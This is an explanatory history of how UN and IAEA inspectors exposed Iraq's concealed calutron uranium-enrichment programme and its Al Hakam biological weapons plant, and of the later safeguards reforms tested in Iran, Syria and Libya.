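The first production plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav state company built it for more than $100 million without learning what it was for. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement* (2003), Iraqi officials told the company that the site would make heavy military equipment, with machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. The company's engineers had to draw up the designs at an Iraqi firm's headquarters and leave them there. If an engineer asked about a particular building, an Iraqi would call it a "technological hall" or something equally vague.

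Once the company handed over a group of finished buildings, its staff could not go back in, so they never saw a separator. They noticed that the Iraqi supervisor often had to consult someone else, and guessed that another company, probably Western European, was supplying the technology.

The separators would have used an enormous amount of electricity, so Iraq buried the power lines to hide the demand. Tarmiya also lacked the air defences and rows of fences that might have suggested it was important. Inspectors later found that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

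Iraq began building a second plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. Iraqi officials later said that it could replace Tarmiya if an attack destroyed it, or else double production. Only Iraqis worked on the second plant, which removed the risk of a foreign builder talking. They reused the Tarmiya plans with small changes to make the job easier. The buildings were 80 to 90 per cent complete when the war began, but had no separators.

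#### Parts

Iraq could buy most of what it needed openly, but a large order for calutron parts might still have made someone curious. The magnets alone needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron. Iraq bought 5,600 tonnes from six European companies for the whole programme, and ordered the pieces in a rough form that revealed little about their purpose. The IAEA (1991) traced one case after its eighth inspection. A Western European foundry received an order for six large pieces from an Iraqi state electrical company. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces, including six identical to the Iraqi ones and twelve that were halves of the same shape. Iraqi workshops then machined the iron into magnet cores. The IAEA accepted that the foundry might have known its customer was Iraq without having any clue what the pieces were for.

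Power supplies were riskier, because few companies made the right kind and Tarmiya needed almost 1,500. Iraq bought about 40, in small orders from seven companies, and copied some of them. One American company sold Iraq six after being told in an official letter that they were for radio-frequency heating and high-voltage testing. Five of the six had the voltage stability that a calutron needs.

For graphite, Iraq settled for a grade just below the one that required an export permit. It could not disguise its orders for hundreds of tonnes of specialised hollow copper conductor, all from one Finnish firm. Iraqi officials worried about these orders, but the firm apparently never asked what the conductor was for.

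The programme also withheld information from its own suppliers. Managers of Iraqi workshops told the IAEA that people would arrive with drawings and materials, decline to identify themselves, and take everything away when the job was done.

### How far it got

Iraq installed the first eight large separators at Tarmiya between February and September 1990. Davis and Kay describe another 17 as being in assembly when the war began, though Albright notes that none was yet in place. Iraq later declared the following output from its two sites, as Albright reports it:

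| | Tuwaitha | Tarmiya |
|---|---|---|
| **Enriched uranium** | about 640 grams | about 685 grams |
| **Average enrichment** | 7.2 per cent | 4 per cent |
| **Highest enrichment** | just over 40 per cent, in 0.06 grams | below 10 per cent |

The Wisconsin Project gives 3 per cent for Tarmiya, but the difference hardly matters because the two batches together contained less than 75 grams of uranium-235, about 0.3 per cent of the 25 kilograms at which the IAEA considers a bomb possible. Jafar's team may have made the few grams of highly enriched uranium from Tuwaitha to quieten critics of its slow progress, as Khidhir Hamza, a former official in the programme, told Albright.

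Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Albright later studied the programme's monthly progress reports and found that it was in worse shape than they had thought. In November 1990, their best month, the eight separators at Tarmiya made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what their designers intended.

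Inspectors had overestimated the machines partly because they misunderstood an Iraqi figure for "availability". They thought it meant the share of time a separator ran at full performance, but it meant the share of each run it spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Jafar also led them to believe that he had solved many of the problems. Albright concludes that Tarmiya could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium before mid-1993, and would probably have taken at least a year or two longer. Starting with low-enriched uranium would have moved the earliest date up to 1992, but Iraq had failed to buy any that was free of safeguards.

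### How outsiders found it

#### The bombing

Before the air war, American planners thought that Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the campaign, an aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the planners that the building was important. Large air raids destroyed the plant and its backup, Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings. Iraq had copied the plans to save effort, but this probably made the backup easier to recognise.

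The bombers wrecked both calutron plants before anyone outside Iraq knew what they were. They missed Rashdiya, a site on the edge of Baghdad that was the centre of Iraq's separate centrifuge programme, because nobody outside Iraq had found it. Many of the calutron magnets also survived.

#### The first inspection

In April 1991 Iraq made two declarations under Resolution 687. It denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons in the first, but in the second it admitted to some material and listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. According to an IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the second declaration left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, the plants that supplied them with uranium compounds, both centrifuge sites and Al Atheer, where Iraq planned to develop the bomb itself.

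The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. Iraqi staff readily showed them the declared reactor fuel, some of which they had buried in farmland during the bombing. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, someone had stripped the suspect buildings, burned records, and scattered rubble from other places to cover the traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was much too large for that purpose. They took photographs but left without learning why.

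Several pieces of information then arrived at nearly the same time. An Iraqi defector who claimed to be an electrical engineer described working on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha immediately after the inspectors left. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped the IAEA understand much more clearly what the plant was for.

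#### The trucks

The second team, which arrived on 22 June, tried to find the discs. Intelligence had traced them to an army camp at Abu Gharaib, but when the inspectors got there the next day, guards refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed crates through the fence and could hear heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq gave them access on 26 June, the camp was empty.

Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of each earlier visit. On 28 June, Kay's team went to another military compound, at Fallujah, without warning. Guards again blocked the gate but allowed some inspectors to climb a water tower, and they saw about a hundred trucks leaving from the back. Other inspectors drove about 30 kilometres around the compound and caught up with the convoy. In the rush to leave, the Iraqis had not properly covered all the equipment, and the inspectors photographed parts of calutron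 magnets. Iraqi security men fired at them, then stopped and searched them, but did not get the film.

When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy at Fallujah. The inspectors spent two days documenting that this convoy did not contain what they had photographed.

The clean-up at Tuwaitha was also a clue. The IAEA's report on these two visits, *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), records that Iraq had levelled Building 80 and a nearby chemistry building far more carefully than other bomb-damaged buildings. Building 80 had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply, far more than its declared use required. Officials described another workshop nearby first as a truck repair shop and then as a machine shop, but one of its cranes was strongly magnetised. At the end of the second visit, the inspectors concluded that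 Iraq had an undeclared electromagnetic enrichment programme.

#### The July declaration

A delegation that included the IAEA's Hans Blix flew to Baghdad to ask for a full declaration but at first did not get one. On 7 July, Iraq gave the third inspection team a list of equipment and its locations. It admitted to enrichment work with calutrons, centrifuges and chemical methods, though it still maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The declaration confirmed the programme's existence about nine years after work on the calutrons began.

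The declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported to the IAEA. Most of the equipment was in pits in the desert. Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick.

Environmental sampling contributed less at this stage. Inspectors had taken swipes from equipment and its surroundings at Tuwaitha, but in July laboratories were still analysing them, and the clean-up made some results inconclusive. By December the IAEA had repeatedly found traces of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, far above anything Iraq said its separators had produced. Iraqi officials feared that a disgruntled citizen had planted the traces, which the IAEA thought highly unlikely. But Iraq's French reactor fuel contained uranium enriched to that level, so the traces alone could not prove that Iraq had enriched any itself.

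#### The car park

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. Officials had removed almost every document from the sites that inspectors visited, and kept moving the records so that inspectors wouldn't find them. In September, Kay returned with 45 specialists and information from intelligence agencies about two buildings in central Baghdad.

At dawn on 23 September the team entered the first building and found design calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. The next morning they searched PC-3's headquarters, across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months, and found records of its staff and purchases. Some inspectors walked out with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes.

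Iraqi forces then held the team in the car park and demanded the documents back. The standoff lasted from 24 to 28 September, and television crews broadcast it around the world. In case they lost the originals, the inspectors read some documents to their headquarters over the telephone and photographed others. Eventually the two sides agreed that both could make copies, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna. In October, Iraq admitted its weapons research and the purpose of Al Atheer.

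### Intelligence, inspectors and admissions

Before the war the IAEA had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, but in 1991 it depended on them for many of its leads, including the location of the magnets and the two buildings in Baghdad. The defector's account made the evidence from Tarmiya much easier to interpret. But the agencies had missed the calutron programme for years and misidentified its largest plant. Iraq could also have explained away satellite photographs of discs on trucks more easily than close-up pictures of magnets.

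Inspectors on the ground could measure a building's power supply, notice that a transformer factory had no machinery for winding coils, and test an Iraqi explanation by asking to see the equipment. They obtained the photographs and documents that made it difficult for Iraq to keep denying, and they found more when they came without warning. They could do all this only because Iraq had to grant them access after its defeat.

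Iraq's admissions saved the inspectors a lot of searching. Iraq told them where the equipment was and how the separators worked, and disclosed uranium that might otherwise have taken years to find. Inspectors could check some of Iraq's claims independently. For example, a UN report on the fourth inspection found that Iraqi workshops could have produced about as many calutron parts as Iraq had declared, which made a large undeclared set less likely.

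But Iraq mostly confessed when it had little choice, and it kept hiding what inspectors had not found. After the July declaration, it claimed that its centrifuge work was a small research project at Tuwaitha and did not disclose its research centre at Rashdiya. In 1992, Davis and Kay suspected that there might be a hidden centrifuge plant, because the centrifuges Iraq surrendered looked too crude for the materials it admitted importing. Iraq had not finished building a plant, but it was hiding the Rashdiya centre and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

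### The crash programme

Iraq also concealed a plan to make a bomb from uranium that the IAEA already knew about. France and the Soviet Union had supplied highly enriched fuel for Iraq's two research reactors. According to the Wisconsin Project, this fuel contained about 41 kilograms of uranium-235. In August 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to extract the uranium and build a weapon within six months. Some of the fuel was not enriched enough for the design, so the scientists planned to enrich it further with 50 centrifuges, which they had not yet built.

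Unlike the calutron programme, this plan relied on fuel that the IAEA had on record, and inspectors would probably have noticed it missing at their next visit. Iraq therefore had to finish quickly or find a way to keep the inspectors out. The IAEA carried out a routine inspection in November 1990, while the preparations were under way. By December, Iraq had installed a chemical plant at Tuwaitha to process the fuel, and hoped to have 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium two or three months later.

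The bombing in January 1991 badly damaged the building. Albright reports that the project was already several months late, and that Iraq could not have finished even a crude device before the summer or the end of that year. A warhead small enough for one of its missiles would have taken much longer. Iraq planned to restart the work on a smaller scale at Tarmiya, but the IAEA began flying the fuel out of the country in November 1991. Inspectors learned about the crash programme only after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. They had first gone to Tuwaitha to count the fuel more than four years earlier.

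## How did UNSCOM expose Iraq's biological weapons plant at Al Hakam?

UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, in the autumn of 1991, a few months after they had uncovered the calutrons. Iraq did not admit what the plant was for until July 1995. The buildings were not hidden, and Iraq let inspectors visit, question staff and install cameras, but told them that the plant made animal feed. UNSCOM, the commission set up under Resolution 687, discredited this story largely by working out how much food for bacteria Iraq had imported and how little of it Iraq could account for.

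### A feed factory in the desert

Iraq built Al Hakam in the desert south of Baghdad between March and December 1988. United Nations (2005) suggests that officials had learned from Al Muthanna, their chemical weapons complex near Samarra. Foreign companies had largely designed and built that complex, and their presence gave away its purpose. No foreign company worked on Al Hakam, and much of its equipment came from other sites in Iraq. Iraq later said, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), that the plant began making botulinum toxin and anthrax in the spring of 1989 and produced more than 14,000 litres of the two in 1990.

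Western intelligence agencies missed Al Hakam, although Smithson notes that its layout copied Al Muthanna's and that it had the kind of heavy security that analysts treated as a sign of weapons work. Coalition aircraft did not bomb it in 1991, but they destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the programme.

Saddam Hussein approved a civilian cover story for Al Hakam in April 1991, the same month that the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological weapons. From June to August, Iraqi staff removed the evidence of weapons work from the programme's sites but kept the remaining buildings and equipment, according to *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) by UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. That summer Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who led the research, made scientists at Al Hakam and at Salman Pak,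 the main research site, sign a document stating that they would face execution if they revealed how far the programme had got.

The first biological inspection team arrived in August. Iraq gave the inspectors about 70 vials of bacteria and other microbes and admitted to some military research at Salman Pak, but denied ever producing agents in bulk. A second team reached Al Hakam in September and found it making, or trying to make, yeast for animal feed. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* records that these inspectors already suspected Iraq had planned the plant as the next stage of a weapons programme.

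The site's layout made the inspectors suspicious. Its three separate areas were spread over about three kilometres by six, and a feed company has little reason to space its buildings so far apart in the desert. UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that Iraq could not produce any public announcement of the plant, though Iraq said it would be one of the largest of its kind in the world. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, claiming that a different organisation would install it somewhere else.

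One building, which supposedly housed animals for feeding, had expensive filters for the air going in and out. Iraq said these would stop animal diseases from spreading, but they would have been more useful if staff were deliberately infecting the animals. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of a laboratory building, Iraq said it had lost that page.

Al Hakam also made little sense as an animal feed business. Taha, who had led biological research at Al Muthanna before Al Hakam existed, told inspectors that Iraq needed at least 200,000 tonnes of feed protein a year. The largest unit she had definite plans for would have made about 500 tonnes. Iraq's military industry organisation ran the plant, not the Agriculture Ministry.

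In September 1991 Iraq told inspectors that the plant made only feed protein, and by the end of 1992 it had added fertiliser and a bacterial pesticide to this cover story. When UNSCOM had samples of the pesticide tested in 1995, nearly all lacked a gene that the bacteria needed to kill insects. UNMOVIC later pointed out that one colony still had the gene, so an unstable strain could have lost it during production. But UNMOVIC agreed with Iraq's eventual admission that the pesticide was part of the cover.

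As at Biopreparat, some of the civilian work was real. The plant grew between 1991 and 1995, and its civilian cover gave Iraq a reason to keep the equipment and trained staff together.

### Three years without proof

These oddities could all have had innocent explanations. A badly run state company might build an uneconomic factory in the wrong place, and a secretive government might put guards around it. During 1991 and 1992 UNSCOM also inspected vaccine plants and other biological sites, and followed up tips about underground facilities. It found equipment that could have been used in a weapons programme, but no conclusive evidence that it had been, and no underground sites matching the tips.

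In the spring of 1994, one inspection report cleared Al Hakam and three vaccine plants. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, cites a former UNSCOM official's recollection that the report infuriated some of the team and UNSCOM's own analysts. The report was wrong about at least two of the four sites, Al Hakam and the Al Dawrah vaccine plant, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin in 1990.

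Experts' assumptions about safety made Al Hakam harder to recognize as a weapons plant. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, French and Russian specialists thought that a weapons plant would have needed a powerful ventilator, which Al Hakam did not have. But Iraq had taken risks that they would not have taken. Smithson writes that inspectors could hardly believe Iraq had produced biological agents in buildings without physical containment barriers. Experts had made a similar mistake about Iraq's obsolete calutrons.

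UNSCOM later installed 16 cameras at Al Hakam, but inspectors could use them only to monitor the plant's activity in 1995, not to find out what it had made in 1990.

### The missing 17 tonnes

In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and foreign governments, and tried to draw up a material balance. UNSCOM (1996) says it applied this method to every category of weapon.

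The most useful item turned out to be growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections, while a weapons plant needs tonnes. In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported a huge quantity, supposedly for the Health Ministry. Middle East Policy Council calls UNSCOM's discovery of this shipment in late 1994 the first breakthrough. UNSCOM published the main figures the following April:

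| Growth medium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agency's imports in 1988 | about 39 |
| Stock that inspectors found in Iraq | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |
| Most that hospitals would have used from 1988 to 1994 | 1.4 |

The last figure comes from Iraq's statement that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Even if the hospitals had used only this shipment for seven years, more than 15 tonnes would still be missing. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives slightly higher figures, 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, which lead to the same conclusion.

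The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally get it in packs of a kilogram or less. This shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It also left out the kinds of medium that Iraqi hospitals used most, but included kinds suitable for growing the bacteria Iraq had admitted studying at Salman Pak.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. It said that officials had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them all, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, no drums had gone to places without riots, such as the Baghdad region, and nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals that lost theirs, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. UNSCOM also found evidence of further purchases in large packages in 1989 and 1990, while the Health Ministry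 went on buying its usual small packs, so the mistake was not a one-off.

The 17 missing tonnes of medium were strong evidence that Iraq was lying. Measuring errors could hardly explain the loss of more than two-fifths of a single shipment, though small errors can add up in a large inventory. But inspectors could not work out from the gap what Iraq had made, how much, or whether any of it still existed. To show that Iraq was lying about weapons, they had to rely more on the size of the drums, the type of medium and the oddities of Al Hakam.

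UNSCOM was also lucky that Iraq had needed to import the medium. Smithson reports that Iraq had trouble buying more in 1990 and developed its own supply. If Iraq had done this a few years earlier, UNSCOM might have had no suspicious shipment to trace.

### Records from abroad

Inspectors could not rely on Iraqi files for the import figures. Iraq gave them documents that supposedly showed the Health Ministry receiving the drums, then admitted it had "recreated" the documents and said the originals were lost or destroyed. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, therefore asked all UN members for records of dual-use equipment Iraq had bought from them.

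The sellers' records showed how much growth medium Iraq had bought, and that it had ordered a ventilator of the type the French and Russian specialists had in mind. Inspectors interviewed Iraqis and matched project code names to work out that the ventilator was meant for Al Hakam, although Iraq had never installed it. The order was therefore evidence against the plant, even though the lack of a ventilator there had earlier seemed to clear it.

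A foreign supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax known to be suitable for weapons. Iraq flatly denied the attempt. UNSCOM also confronted Iraq with evidence that it had bought four machines for filling containers. Iraq replied that the machines were for making pesticide at Salman Pak and that bombing had destroyed them. But it had earlier said that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none.

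This method depended on governments being willing to share records of sales that might embarrass their own companies, and some did so only in private. When a British MP asked in April 1995 which Western firms had supplied Iraq's biological programme, a minister answered that the government did not comment in detail on such information (Hansard, 1995). In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's purchases (UNSCOM, 1999).

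### Iraq's admissions

After the autumn review, inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and in February 1995 UNSCOM confronted the government with its conclusions. Iraq changed its account in stages over the next six months:

| Date in 1995 | Iraq's account |
|---|---|
| March | Ten people had done a little defensive research |
| 1 July | Iraq had an offensive programme and produced two agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but put none into weapons |
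| 4 August | The same, in a formal declaration |
| 17 August | Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and had worked on more agents at more sites |

At the same time, Iraq was trying to bargain for an end to UN sanctions. In May, Iraqi officials said they could resolve UNSCOM's biological questions, but only after it agreed to close the other files, according to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). After the July admission, Iraq threatened to stop cooperating altogether if the Security Council had made no progress towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

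On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. A week later Iraq dropped its deadline. It invited Ekeus back to Baghdad and claimed that Kamel had hidden the information without telling other senior leaders. This is hard to believe, since Smithson writes that Taha briefed Saddam himself on important biological matters.

On 17 August, Ekeus got the new account of the weapons but no documents to support it. He complained about this in public on 20 August, as he prepared to fly home. An Iraqi general soon contacted him and suggested that, on his way to the airfield, he visit a farm that had supposedly belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus and his team found boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned missile parts.

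The boxes held well over half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. They disproved Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all its weapons records in 1991. UNSCOM still doubted that the records were complete, because the boxes did not include the files of the military industry headquarters or the Defence Ministry's archives.

UNSCOM ordered Al Hakam to stop work in December 1995. In May and June 1996, Iraqis under UNSCOM's supervision blew up the buildings and buried the remains. United Nations (1996) announced on 20 June that the demolition was complete. The Iraqis also destroyed about 28 tonnes of growth medium and other ingredients from Al Hakam and four other stores. Iraq showed inspectors where it had dumped biological agent at the plant in 1991, and laboratories found raised levels of anthrax spores in samples from the site.

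### Had UNSCOM proved its case before Kamel left?

Iraq admitted Al Hakam's purpose five weeks before Kamel defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing the biological programme. Ekeus first learned about the filled bombs and warheads from Iraqi officials in Baghdad, who probably confessed because they expected Kamel to talk. Ekeus met Kamel only afterwards, on his way back through Jordan.

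They had good reason to worry, because Iraq's programme was small and had a short chain of command, whereas Biopreparat's managers often knew only their own part of the Soviet programme. According to Smithson, Kamel had chosen the agents and the weapons to carry them, and in 1990 he ordered the weapons to be filled quickly. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and the regime executed him.

In its *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), UNSCOM said that by February 1995 it had reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons and had built Al Hakam for that purpose. But it wrote this after Iraq had confessed. In April and June 1995, UNSCOM's published case had stopped short of proof. It had told the Security Council only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used its purchases to produce biological agents. UNSCOM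 may have been more confident in private than it was willing to say in public, especially while it was trying to persuade Iraq to talk.

By the time Kamel left, UNSCOM had shown that Iraq's story was false and had obtained an admission that Al Hakam made biological agents. It had not established how many weapons Iraq had filled or obtained a full list of the sites involved. Smithson credits UNSCOM's inspections with confirming the Iraqi programme to outsiders, whereas defectors come first on the equivalent list for the Soviet Union. Smithson seems right that inspections confirmed the programme's existence, but seems to give them too much credit for revealing its extent.

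The August admissions also left questions unresolved. International experts met in Baghdad in July 1998 to review Iraq's latest biological declaration and concluded that they could not verify it, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. UNSCOM said in its January 1999 report that it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its weapons and bulk agents in 1991, but it had few records to prove it.

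### Investigating the concealment

After the discovery at the chicken farm, Iraqi officials explained how they had hidden the papers. In the summer of 1991, a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to pack up their most important documents at short notice. Representatives of Iraq's special security organisations then collected the boxes, without written orders or receipts.

This meant UNSCOM could also investigate the people who had moved and guarded the boxes, who might still have other documents or even weapons. By the spring of 1997, UNSCOM (1997) had concluded that Iraq's concealment policy was meant to deceive inspectors and preserve a limited but significant weapons capability.

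Inspectors now wanted to enter some of Iraq's most sensitive sites. In June 1996, while one team was supervising the last demolitions at Al Hakam, Iraq refused to let another into several sites that UNSCOM was investigating for their part in the concealment, saying that access would endanger national security. On 12 June the Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access, and ten days later Ekeus and the Iraqi government agreed on a joint programme of work.

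Iraq's objection was convenient but had some substance. To find out how the security organisations hid documents, inspectors had to learn where those organisations worked, how they communicated and what they guarded. A government planning to attack Iraq or overthrow Saddam would have wanted much the same information. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* accepts that Iraq's protests about access seemed, at least on the surface, to reflect some legitimate concerns.

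### The spying charge

Iraq accused UNSCOM of being more interested in gathering intelligence than in disarmament, and for a time it banned American inspectors. It also said the inspections were an excuse to keep sanctions in place forever.

The first charge was plausible because of how UNSCOM worked. Governments lent it almost all its staff and paid their salaries, and the United States supplied satellite images and U-2 spy plane flights. Smithson describes sessions in which inspectors who had been to Iraqi sites explained to American analysts why their readings of the images were wrong, and the analysts' interpretations then improved. This helped the inspections, but it also taught American intelligence more about Iraq.

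In January 1999, soon after the inspections ended, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping on the concealment effort for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM disarm Iraq, not using it to undermine the Iraqi government.

The charge about sanctions is weaker, at least for the years when Ekeus led UNSCOM. In June 1995 he reported that Iraq had done most of what the UN required on missiles and chemical weapons, which suggests he wasn't trying to prolong the embargo. Two months later, the documents from the chicken farm showed that his assessment had been too generous, because Iraq had hidden the scale of its work on VX, a nerve agent.

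Iraq was also hiding a real biological programme during the first four years of its complaints. That does not clear the intelligence agencies, because one of UNSCOM's main supporters could have used the access for something else while UNSCOM looked for real weapons.

After the inspections ended, a UN panel recommended replacing UNSCOM with a fully independent body. The replacement, UNMOVIC, therefore employed its staff on UN contracts instead of borrowing them from governments. It still had a unit to handle information from outside sources.

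## What changed in nuclear inspection after Iraq, and did it work?

Before 1991, governments assumed that national intelligence agencies would notice a secret nuclear site, and left the IAEA to check the declared ones. The IAEA acknowledged in 1994 that Iraq had proved this assumption wrong, because the location of its calutron plants became known only after the Gulf War. The agency spent much of the 1990s acquiring better ways to look for undeclared sites. It has since shown that several governments were lying, but in the best-known cases others had told it where to look.

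### The reforms

#### Earlier notice of new plants

In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Each state had to accept the change separately. Iran did so only in February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports with that title that year.

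#### Environmental sampling

Anyone who works with uranium leaves invisible particles on walls, floors and equipment, and some can survive a thorough clean-up. Inspectors wipe a surface and send the cloth to a laboratory. Even a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across holds roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for the laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235. If that share is higher than in natural uranium, somebody enriched the uranium.

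Inspectors swiped surfaces for traces of nuclear material in Iraq from 1991, and the IAEA made this a regular inspection measure in 1996. Swipes are good at exposing lies about past activity. They are less useful for finding an unknown site because, as the National Academies note, inspectors normally take them inside a plant or immediately outside it. Searching a whole region for traces would need separate approval from the IAEA's board. A particle also cannot show where the uranium was enriched, because it may have arrived on a second-hand machine.

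#### Satellite images and intelligence

The IAEA also began accepting tips from intelligence agencies, and from about 2000 it could buy commercial satellite images sharp enough to show individual buildings. Both can point inspectors to undeclared sites. Images can also show when construction started, but not what is happening inside a building.

Governments choose which intelligence to give the IAEA, and may not let the agency show it to the accused state. When Iran dismissed some documents about alleged weapons work as forgeries, the agency suggested that the governments that had supplied the documents share more of them with Iran (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2009).

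#### The Additional Protocol

The biggest reform was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. A state signs it as a supplement to its safeguards agreement. The ordinary agreement covers nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Under the Protocol, a state must also declare:

- uranium mines and the mills that process their ore
- nuclear fuel research, even if it uses no nuclear material
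- workshops that make centrifuge parts, and plants that make heavy water, which some reactors need
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment and, if the IAEA asks, imports
- every building on a nuclear site, with a description of its use

Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

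These powers would have made it much harder for Iraq to hide its nuclear work. During a routine visit to Tuwaitha, inspectors could have asked to see Building 80, where Iraq was running its first calutrons. Tarmiya would still have been hard to find, because it was not on a declared site and inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it.

The Protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both the Protocol and an ordinary safeguards agreement in force, while 47 had only the ordinary agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed the Protocol. Others, including Iran and Algeria, had signed it but not brought it into force. Algeria signed in 2018, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional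 Protocols*. The versions for India and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons differ significantly from the standard text. The United States does not have to declare any nuclear activities under the treaty, according to NTI (2021), an American non-profit organisation.

### Four tests

Since 1997, outsiders have exposed secret nuclear work in Iran (twice), Syria and Libya. The table lists Iran's Natanz plant and the Kalaye workshop separately, although they were part of the same programme.

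| | Start of work | First suspicion | Confirmation | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natanz, Iran** | 1985 for the centrifuge programme | By late 2001 | February 2003 | Satellite images and purchase records, then Iran's admission |
| **Kalaye, Iran** | 1997 | By February 2003 | October 2003 | Uranium particles and missing gas, then Iran's admission |
| **Fordow, Iran** | 2006, or 2007 according to Iran | Disputed, but before 2009 | September 2009 | Intelligence on the site, then Iran's admission |
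| **Al-Kibar, Syria** | About 2001 | By 2005 | 2008 by the United States, 2026 by the IAEA | Photographs of the interior, later the reactor's fuel |
| **Libya's centrifuges** | 1995 | About 2000 | December 2003 | Intelligence on the suppliers and a seized cargo |

### Natanz and the Kalaye workshop

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman named two "top secret" nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, and said front companies were buying the equipment (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

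Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that the NCRI is often wrongly credited with the discovery. He cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002, American officials gave the IAEA the site's coordinates. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, confirmed the timing that December. The NCRI also misidentified the plant as a factory for nuclear fuel.

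Lewis is probably right that American intelligence knew about the sites before the NCRI did. Hibbs published his account within months of the events, and ElBaradei had no obvious reason to flatter American intelligence. Lewis also believes that someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which is harder to check. The press conference still mattered, because until then the IAEA had been studying satellite photographs of the sites in private. ElBaradei asked Iran about the press reports in September. Iran agreed to a visit in October, but it did not take place until February 2003.

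At Natanz, Iran showed ElBaradei a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place, and a much larger plant under construction for over 50,000 machines. Building both plants in secret may have been legal for most of the time, because Iran was still under the 180-day rule. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there on 25 June 2003, so it should have sent the IAEA the design by late December 2002. It sent the design in May 2003, but the agency did not include Natanz in the lists of Iranian breaches it drew up that June and November.

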